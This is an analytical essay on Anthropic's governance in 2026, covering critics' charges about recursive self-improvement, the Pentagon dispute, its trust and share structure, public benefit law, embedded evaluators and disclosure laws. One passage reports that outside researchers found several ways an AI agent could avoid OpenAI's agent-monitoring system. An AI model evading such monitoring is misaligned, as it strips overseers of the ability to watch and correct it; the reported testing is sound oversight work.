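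Even if Adler is right, Anthropic could be more careful than its rivals. Suppose Anthropic has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. For a careless rival, both chances are 20%. Anthropic then adds 5 percentage points to the total risk, and the rival adds 4. In this example, Anthropic is the company most likely to cause a catastrophe because it is ahead, but the world would be safer if Anthropic built superintelligence first than if the rival did.

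### Whether the central charge is true

Anthropic's documents show that it both warns about recursive self-improvement and pursues it. In the amended prospectus, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, and about a week later it declared the threshold met. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) adds that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, and quotes Anthropic as saying it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves."

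The claim that Anthropic "races to build it first" relies more on interpretation, since a company might automate research just to save money. But Mowshowitz found that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it closed the loop by having AI improve AI. In September Amodei had written that such work "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Anthropic cannot easily treat the work as optional after telling investors that its business depends on it.

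Some of the supporting accusations are weaker. Tegmark wrote that Anthropic's executives wear "two faces", warning the public while boasting to investors in private, but the prospectus and the June post about delegating research were both public. Mowshowitz had a better complaint, that Anthropic mentioned the danger to human survival only briefly in the prospectus and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors did read there that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but they got a milder account than readers of Amodei's essays.

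The institute also cites a 2023 investor pitch that promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" as evidence that Anthropic was working toward recursive self-improvement all along. The phrase may have referred to Constitutional AI, which makes a model better behaved and does not involve AI designing its successor.

It is only partly fair to say that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges. It announced the February change openly and explained it at length, but drew little attention to some earlier revisions. On lobbying, the institute says that Anthropic would not support a California safety bill until legislators removed key provisions, and that experts criticized its recent draft of a federal law for weakening state efforts.

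Anthropic also wants laws that would slow its own work, but these laws could still help the company. Futurism observed in June that an industry-wide stop at that point would cement Anthropic's dominance. A law can benefit both the public and the company that proposes it. It would be revealing to see whether Anthropic still supported a mandatory slowdown after falling behind.

### Anthropic's reply

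Anthropic denies that warning about AI and building it are inconsistent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He described a "middle way" between the two, which for Anthropic is the race to the top. After the listing, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to this vision.

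Amodei argued in November that when many companies and countries can build powerful AI, the danger depends on how they train it, how well they test it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He added that people are wrong to think of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. If he is right, issuing warnings is part of Anthropic's job, because a developer at the frontier sees problems early.

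Anthropic's position on slowing down changed during the year. When it dropped its commitment to pause in February, Jared Kaplan said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune (2026)). In June, Anthropic said that frontier AI companies, including itself, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. By September, Amodei was writing that developers "must slow the pace", partly because AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. Mowshowitz still concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

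A month later Anthropic did so, slightly. It postponed its next large training run. It also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to make future models more capable. This is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes to make compulsory (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic called it an experiment and a small first step.

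The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the driver needs to stop. After reading the new pledge, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. If six more generations of models come before superintelligence, the pledged waits add up to at most 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, since Anthropic can keep using its older models for research during the waits. Compulsory waits of 60 to 90 days per generation would add 12 to 18 months in total.

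Anthropic's two main arguments are also in tension. It says that it influences rivals by example, but also that they would not follow if it stopped. Both can be true if rivals copy safety measures that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a policy, and ignore those that require a lot, such as delaying a model for a year. But then the race to the top produces only the first kind, and Anthropic has to rely on governments for the rest.

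Soares accepts more of Anthropic's reasoning than one might expect from a signer of the statement. He says he does not know whether being able to build a dangerous technology more safely than others justifies building it, but he argues that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, proposing compulsory waits counts in Anthropic's favor and reassuring investors counts against it. An advantage of this standard is that outsiders can check it by looking at which laws a company supports, without knowing what its leaders privately believe.

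### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has refused a powerful customer at least once. In 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon, which later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. On February 27, 2026, three days after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. The label threatened Anthropic's business with every company that also worked for the military.

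Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. Anthropic was still suing when it filed its draft prospectus on June 1, according to AnIntent's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO at a $965 Billion Valuation*.

The contract was a small loss, worth at most about 4% of the $4.7 billion that Anthropic earned in the first quarter of 2026. The label was a much greater threat. Few customers can have left because of it, since revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, but Anthropic could not have known that in February. It risked a large loss to keep limits it considered important, which a company that cared only about income would be unlikely to do.

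Resource dependence theory offers a less flattering explanation of the refusal. Anthropic could replace the Pentagon as a customer more easily than it could replace its researchers, many of whom would have objected if it had given in. Pfeffer and Salancik would expect a company in that position to refuse. The refusal could still have been sincere, but the theory suggests that Anthropic is most likely to keep its principles when its staff agree with them, and less likely when keeping them would reduce the value of the staff's equity.

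The refusal was also narrow, and Anthropic kept working with the government on national security. By June it had reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The government also kept trying to control the company. That month the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models.

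Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement contained similar limits. Anthropic's refusal may have helped set a standard if those limits work, but otherwise the Pentagon just changed suppliers. According to Alex Turner's account of his resignation, Google agreed to almost any use the government wanted, so at least one rival accepted terms Anthropic had rejected.

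In April Anthropic also withheld its model Mythos Preview from general release because it could attack computer systems. Like the Pentagon dispute, this is hard to explain as simple drift toward profit. Both cases show that Anthropic will give up some income to prevent misuse of a finished model. But the November critics were more worried about how fast Anthropic builds the next model, and it has delayed that work by only weeks.

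### Whether each rescuer becomes the next danger

The critics' fear of Anthropic resembles the fear that led its founders to leave OpenAI.

| Laboratory | What its founders feared | Who later feared it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Rival developers racing to build AGI | Musk, Altman and the other founders of OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Google and DeepMind controlling AGI | The founders of Anthropic |
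| Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI and others building AI carelessly | Coxon and the signers of the November statement |

One explanation is that founders who want to stop a dangerous developer need a laboratory strong enough to compete with it. They raise money, hire the developer's researchers and release models. The older laboratory speeds up to stay ahead, so the new one has to speed up too. After some years, people who joined the field because of the original danger see another company racing, with more money at stake than the one before it.

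Three linked cases are weak evidence for a law. The same people appear in several of them, and the list would leave out laboratories that failed to compete, because people have little reason to fear a company that cannot build anything dangerous. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has competed for researchers and capital, but by the end of 2025 it had released nothing and attracted no comparable campaign. MIRI also set out to build AI, but changed its mind before it had anything that could start a race.

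People can also fear whichever company leads, even if that company has made things safer. If OpenAI had no serious competitor, the protesters might have been outside its offices instead. To show that Anthropic made matters worse, critics need evidence of what its rivals would have done without it.

Internal records would be the best evidence. If OpenAI's emails showed that it had shortened a safety test to match an Anthropic release, they would be direct evidence that competition did harm. Musk's lawsuit proved that such emails can become public. The case for Anthropic's entry would also be weaker if Anthropic and its rivals had similar rates of serious accidents, because it depends on Anthropic being considerably more careful.

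Evidence of the opposite would include a rival adopting an expensive safeguard because Anthropic had shown that it worked, or a government acting on a danger that only Anthropic had found. The first example would be more convincing if the safeguard delayed the rival's products, since companies will readily copy measures that require little sacrifice.

The effect on timing is harder to judge. It depends on both how much sooner powerful AI arrives and how many safety researchers Anthropic adds to the field. Critics tend to count the lost years, and Anthropic the added researchers. Suppose that making powerful AI safe takes 900 researcher-years, and that without Anthropic 100 people would work on safety for ten years before powerful AI arrived. They would finish with a year to spare. If Anthropic's entry shortens the ten years to eight, the field needs 113 researchers to finish in time. If Anthropic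 brings in 50 people who would otherwise have done something else, the field finishes after six years, with two years to spare. If it mostly hires from other safety groups and adds only five, the work is unfinished when powerful AI arrives.

The evidence is mixed. The Future of Life Institute cites a METR report to argue that Anthropic's work on self-improvement has made AI development almost twice as fast. This is the most worrying figure, though it does not measure how much OpenAI would have sped up without Anthropic as a competitor. In Anthropic's favor, rivals adopted similar safety policies within months, but they mostly kept the right to weaken them if competitors did.

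Unlike their predecessors, most of the people who now fear Anthropic have not responded by starting another competitor. Coxon joined a protest instead of founding a fourth laboratory, and the protesters asked for a ban that would cover every company. They may fail, as MIRI has so far.

Anthropic plans to begin its postponed training run in January 2027. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind announce comparable delays by then, Anthropic will have its best evidence yet that rivals follow its example even when it is expensive. If they use the weeks of delay to catch up, Kaplan will have been right that one company's restraint achieves little, but Anthropic will find it harder to argue that staying at the frontier makes its rivals careful.

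## Which governance arrangements limit drift

Anthropic's leaders postponed their next training run voluntarily, but restraint is more dependable when someone outside management can insist on it. Four questions can help judge whether a person or group can do that: whether they can stop a profitable but harmful change, how much they know about it, what they would lose by acting, and whether they have ever acted. OpenAI's directors had ample power in November 2023, but most of those who used it lost their seats within days. DeepMind's ethics board supposedly had power too, but outsiders never learned whether it met.

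### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors make money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Making Anthropic a public benefit corporation did not affect who chose its directors. So in 2023, after a large funding round, Anthropic created a special class of shares and gave it to a new trust. The shares let the trust elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic.

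An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, which serves an aim and has no such beneficiaries, so its founding agreement has to name someone who can enforce it. The agreement names Anthropic and groups of shareholders that have held a large enough stake for long enough. They can apparently sue only if the trustees break the trust's rules, so disliking a director is not enough. Members of the public, whom the trust is supposed to protect, cannot sue, so only Anthropic and those shareholders could take the trustees to court if they became lazy or too friendly with management.

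Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. According to Zinner, the trustees have since elected their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a board committee. They serve one-year terms, and their colleagues can re-elect them indefinitely. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who called relying on five such people "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

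Turnover among the trustees has been high. By October 2026 only one of the original five was left, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other trustees at that point as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) had announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was joining, but he was no longer on the list. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the original trustees, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September.

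Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety. They may be very good at judging whether a chief executive is honest, which mattered a great deal at OpenAI, but they would have to rely on others to judge a technical argument that a model is safe.

The trustees have little to lose by acting. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic explained that trustees have no financial stake in the company beyond a fee for their service. The fee is hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which might make a trustee slightly reluctant to cause trouble, but their fellow trustees, not the company, decide whether they stay.

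The trust elects and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but it can do so only through those directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic told investors the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. But the company must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

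For most of 2026 the trust did not have its majority on Anthropic's board. Its fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined in April, but another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The trust had still not replaced Kreps in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). By leaving his seat empty, the trust gave up its main power for months. The board had three directors from the trust and three others, and Anthropic's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

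### The founders' share

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give its seven co-founders control of most shareholder votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic went public in November and has five classes of shares, according to its prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Part in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
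| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few specified matters | No |

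The general vote elects the three directors the trust does not choose. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

The seven founders own roughly a tenth of the company, and Lichtenberg calculates that each could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the controlling vote. The share that carries this vote loses its power once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders.

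Founders' control is common in technology. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. It also prevents the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales said leads to amoral drift, because a bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the votes.

Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under the new structure, according to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

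### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that would earn $20 billion a year, and its safety tests are inconclusive. The founders want to release it in March, but the trustees want to wait until September. The public shareholders agree with the founders because they expect a delay to cut the share price by 20%.

1. The trustees cannot order a delay. They can explain their worries to the four directors they elected.
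2. If all four agree with them, the board votes 4–3 to wait. If one of the four prefers March, the vote goes 4–3 the other way. If one of the four seats is empty, the vote is 3–3, and under the rule that applied before the offering, Dario Amodei would break the tie.
3. The trust can replace a director who voted for March, but the model might be public by the time it has found someone.
4. The public shareholders cannot remove any director, even if they all vote together. They can sell their shares, which lowers the value of everyone else's.
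5. The founders can ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. An employee with $5 million in shares expects the delay to cost her $1 million. She may also know the model well enough to be afraid of it.

Anthropic's employees can vote, so they could decide the outcome of a dispute, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 by threatening to resign.

If the founders want to wait and only the public shareholders object, the delay stands, because the founders and the trust together elect the whole board. If three founders want March, three want September and one abstains, the public shareholders in effect choose the three directors outside the trust's control. The shareholders would therefore have the most influence when the founders could not agree whether the model was safe. Anthropic's structure protects well against impatient investors, but much less well against impatient founders with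 a loyal staff.

The dispute might never reach the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to let the directors decide on such a release. OpenAI's rules are clearer. Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can stop the release even if the model meets the company's thresholds.

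### Is the trust too weak or too strong?

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected to the original design because shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had not shown that the trust could act against their wishes. Loops complained in October that the trust agreement was still secret.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School see the shareholders' override as the trust's best feature. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their study of the three companies that have given "mission guardians" the power to override investors. The first was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the parent company accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

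In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold pension fund investments in Unilever, whose market value fell by $20–26 billion in the following months, partly for other reasons, including its failed bid for another company's consumer business. Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

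Fried and Reiter's second case is OpenAI, where directors who distrusted Altman ended up strengthening his position. They conclude that guardians with too much power do reckless things that backfire. Fried expects Anthropic's trustees to push the company somewhat but to back off before investors become angry enough to remove them.

This argument is less reassuring if the trustees ever need to stop something investors badly want, since that is when the trustees would back off. The guardians in both earlier cases also failed because someone found a way around them, which could equally be a reason to give guardians more secure powers. Three companies are too few to settle the question. Fried was also describing the structure as it was before the founders' share existed. Investors were supposed to restrain the trustees, but now the founders and employees, whose decisions the trust is supposed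 to check, can do so.

The trustees have used their power to appoint directors. Nobody has reported them removing a director or blocking a decision, though their private objections may have changed some decisions before outsiders heard of them.

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

The duty to balance profit against the public benefit mainly lets a PBC's directors turn down money. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company. A PBC's directors could have weighed the sale's effect on public debate.

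Making directors pursue the public benefit is much harder. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance that benefit against other interests, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's first-day trading value of $1.75 trillion, 2% would have cost $35 billion. Going public made it far cheaper to qualify to sue, because about 24,000 shares at the offering price are now enough, and a safety group with a rich supporter could afford those.

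A group that sued the directors would probably lose. A court has to accept the directors' decision if they were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Suppose Anthropic's directors read a long safety assessment that puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, and then release a model worth $20 billion a year. They were informed, and many sensible people would agree with them. A director's shares in the company do not by themselves count as a personal interest. The plaintiffs would need something like proof that the directors never read the assessment.

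Delaware also requires a PBC to report to its shareholders every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but the company can choose how to measure this and need not hire an outside auditor. Delaware's courts have rarely ruled on the balancing duty since the state created the form in 2013. The few other listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller than Anthropic and have had less reason to test the duty.

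*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money "in favor of financial interest". That is a little too sweeping, because Anthropic risked a large loss to keep its limits on military use, while Google accepted nearly any use. But three companies are too few to separate the effect of legal form from that of different founders and staff. Lévesque is right that all three need enormous amounts of capital, and the public benefit corporation form does not reduce that need.

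### Companies owned by foundations

A foundation that owns a company outright has more power than either Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the shareholders of a public benefit corporation. Foundation-owned companies are common in Denmark, where foundations control the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg.

Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured "managerial distance", or how much the foundation's board differed from the company's in its members and procedures. Companies with more distance performed better financially. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies.

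OpenAI started badly on managerial distance, because its two boards had nearly the same members when it restructured. Christiano has since become a Foundation director who observes the company's board without sitting on it, as does Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair. But the nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

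The Danish studies measured profit, stability and survival, not resistance to drift. A foundation could keep a company alive for a century while letting it drift from its purpose. Most of these companies also never needed capital on the scale that AI requires. Hansmann and Thomsen did not assign boards at random, so better-run foundations may have chosen more independent boards.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has used its power over the company it controls. It owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but has about 77% of the votes. In October 2025, the chair and six other directors agreed to leave after a disagreement with the foundation, which thought the board had been too slow to respond to competition in the American market for obesity drugs. A nonprofit with firm control of a company may therefore use that control to make the company more competitive.

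### What social enterprises do with their boards

Johanna Mair, Judith Mayer and Eva Lutz surveyed 70 social enterprises for *Navigating Institutional Plurality* (2015) to learn how hybrid organizations govern themselves. They found two broad types. Conforming hybrids mostly followed one template, either a charity's or a business's. Dissenting hybrids tried to balance the two, in some cases by rejecting a usual practice, combining parts of both templates, or inventing something new.

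Anthropic is a dissenting hybrid, with shares like a business and a trust that is closer to a charity's board. It can take some encouragement from the other organizations in the survey that have combined the two templates. But the survey does not show that dissenting hybrids drift less, because it describes organizations at one time, and a test of drift would have to follow them for years. The enterprises were also far smaller than a frontier developer. If a training center for unemployed people slowly turns into an ordinary business, its trainees suffer, but its directors usually have time to notice and correct the change. The directors of an AI company may have to decide within weeks whether a model is too dangerous to release.

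### Evaluators inside the companies

Directors and trustees cannot stop a danger they do not know about. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of the evaluation group METR access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. According to Mowshowitz, embedded evaluators were the only part of Amodei's proposals for pacing AI that Anthropic committed in the October prospectus to adopt on its own, without its rivals.

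OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask a group to delay publication.

The best argument for embedded evaluators is that they find gaps in a lab's monitoring. Before the November agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR published these findings in October, and OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. A real change followed the public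 report, although the change did not require OpenAI to give up much income.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but METR has less power than those examiners. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and their agency can fine it or restrict its business. METR cannot penalize the companies, and it keeps its access only while they allow it. METR refuses AI companies' money, but under Pfeffer and Salancik's theory access is a resource too, and only Anthropic can grant access to Anthropic. Embedding METR at two rival companies helps, because it would still have work to do if one of them expelled it.

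Even bank examiners can become too close to the banks they supervise. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, claimed that the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. METR has so far published unwelcome conclusions about both companies and kept its access. A harder test would be a report that gave customers or regulators a reason to reject a company's main product.

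### Laws that require disclosure

California's law on safety frameworks, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt. A developer that substantially changes its framework must publish its reasons. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

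New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The European Union's rules are tougher, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice send their frameworks to its AI Office, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. Few other outsiders have that power over an American developer, but the power is new and largely untested.

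A $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion at the same rate.

Disclosure laws work best against decoupling, in which a company's conduct departs from its stated policy. Before 2026, an AI company that ignored its own safety policy risked embarrassment, but in California it now breaks the law. Anthropic's policy is also easier to compare with its conduct, because the company must report serious incidents to the state.

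California's law is only as strict as each company's own policy, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer a lenient one. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after the law took effect, but the law cannot have been the original reason, because Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change months before the legislature passed the law. The incentive to be lenient will still affect the next policy that Anthropic or a rival writes. Lawmakers could reduce it by setting a minimum standard, but the companies know more than lawmakers do about what a good standard is.

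### Protection for staff who object

Employees often know about a harmful change before any trustee or regulator does, but they can lose a lot by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' vested shares unless they promised never to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists revealed it.

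California's law now forbids frontier developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger, but this protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage such risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to raise concerns and give whoever uses it monthly updates on their response. Other employees have general protection for reporting illegal acts. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in a 2024 open letter that this general protection does not help much when the dangerous activity is legal.

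Anthropic's public offering gave its staff one more protection. Federal law forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report that the company has misled its investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay whistleblowers 10–30% of large penalties. If Anthropic told investors that a model was well controlled, an engineer who knew otherwise could report this as securities fraud. The protection covers deception, so it would not apply if Anthropic disclosed the danger and went ahead anyway.

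Better protection for employees who report concerns makes warnings more likely and earlier, which is valuable given how late the Manhattan Project's scientists objected. But someone with power still has to act on the warning. Protected employees may also be wrong, and a company will start telling its staff less if they report every disagreement to the authorities.

### Limits on employees' shares

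The superstakeholder argument suggests that a safety-minded company should give its staff less equity. An engineer who earns $500,000 a year and has $10 million in shares loses $1 million, two years' pay, if a delay cuts the share price by 10%. With $1 million in shares, she would lose only $100,000 and find it easier to support the delay.

One objection is that she would take a job with a rival offering the full $10 million, and the careful company would lose the people it needs. Limits on everyone's shares work only if competitors adopt them too. OpenAI's staff might well have revolted in 2023 even without shares.

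A narrower limit seems more practical. The company could pay the people who judge whether a model is safe entirely in cash, as Anthropic already does with its trustees. If there were 50 such people, paying each an extra $1 million a year to replace their shares would cost $50 million, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's current annualized revenue. This would reduce the pressure on them but not remove it, because they would still work beside colleagues whose savings depended on their judgments.

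### Power and knowledge in different hands

| Who might stop a harmful change | Power | Knowledge | Cost of acting | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | Replace four of seven directors | Limited, mostly from the company | At most a fee | Appointments only |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Halt a release | Potentially good | Possible staff revolt | No halt made public |
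| A PBC's shareholders | Sue, with little chance of winning | Public information | Legal fees | Almost none |
| Foundation owners | Replace the board | Depends on their distance from managers | Some of their own wealth | Novo Nordisk in 2025, for commercial reasons |
| Embedded evaluators | Publish | Very good | Future access | Found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring |
| California's attorney general | Seek fines for breaking a published policy | Incident reports | Little | New |
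| European Commission | Restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | What it can demand from the company | Political and trade conflict | New |
| Employees | Resign together, or vote at Anthropic | Very good | Jobs and shares | Reversed the 2023 dismissal |

Employees know about problems and have the power to act on them, but they also have the most to lose. The evaluators know nearly as much and own no shares, but they cannot stop anything. The trustees can act and have less to lose than employees, but they may hear of a problem only after management has decided how to describe it.

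One fairly cheap improvement would be to let METR's staff report directly to the trustees, without redactions, and let the trustees delay a release for up to 60 days while the board reviewed it. If Anthropic then wanted to proceed, its directors would have to overrule a written warning. They would find it harder to convince a court that they had been uninformed, and an investor or regulator would know whom to question. Fried worries that trusts like this one put "sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business, and a mistaken 60-day hold on a model that earns $20 billion a year would delay about $3.3 billion in revenue. Amodei has already proposed a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, so he should find it hard to object to the length.
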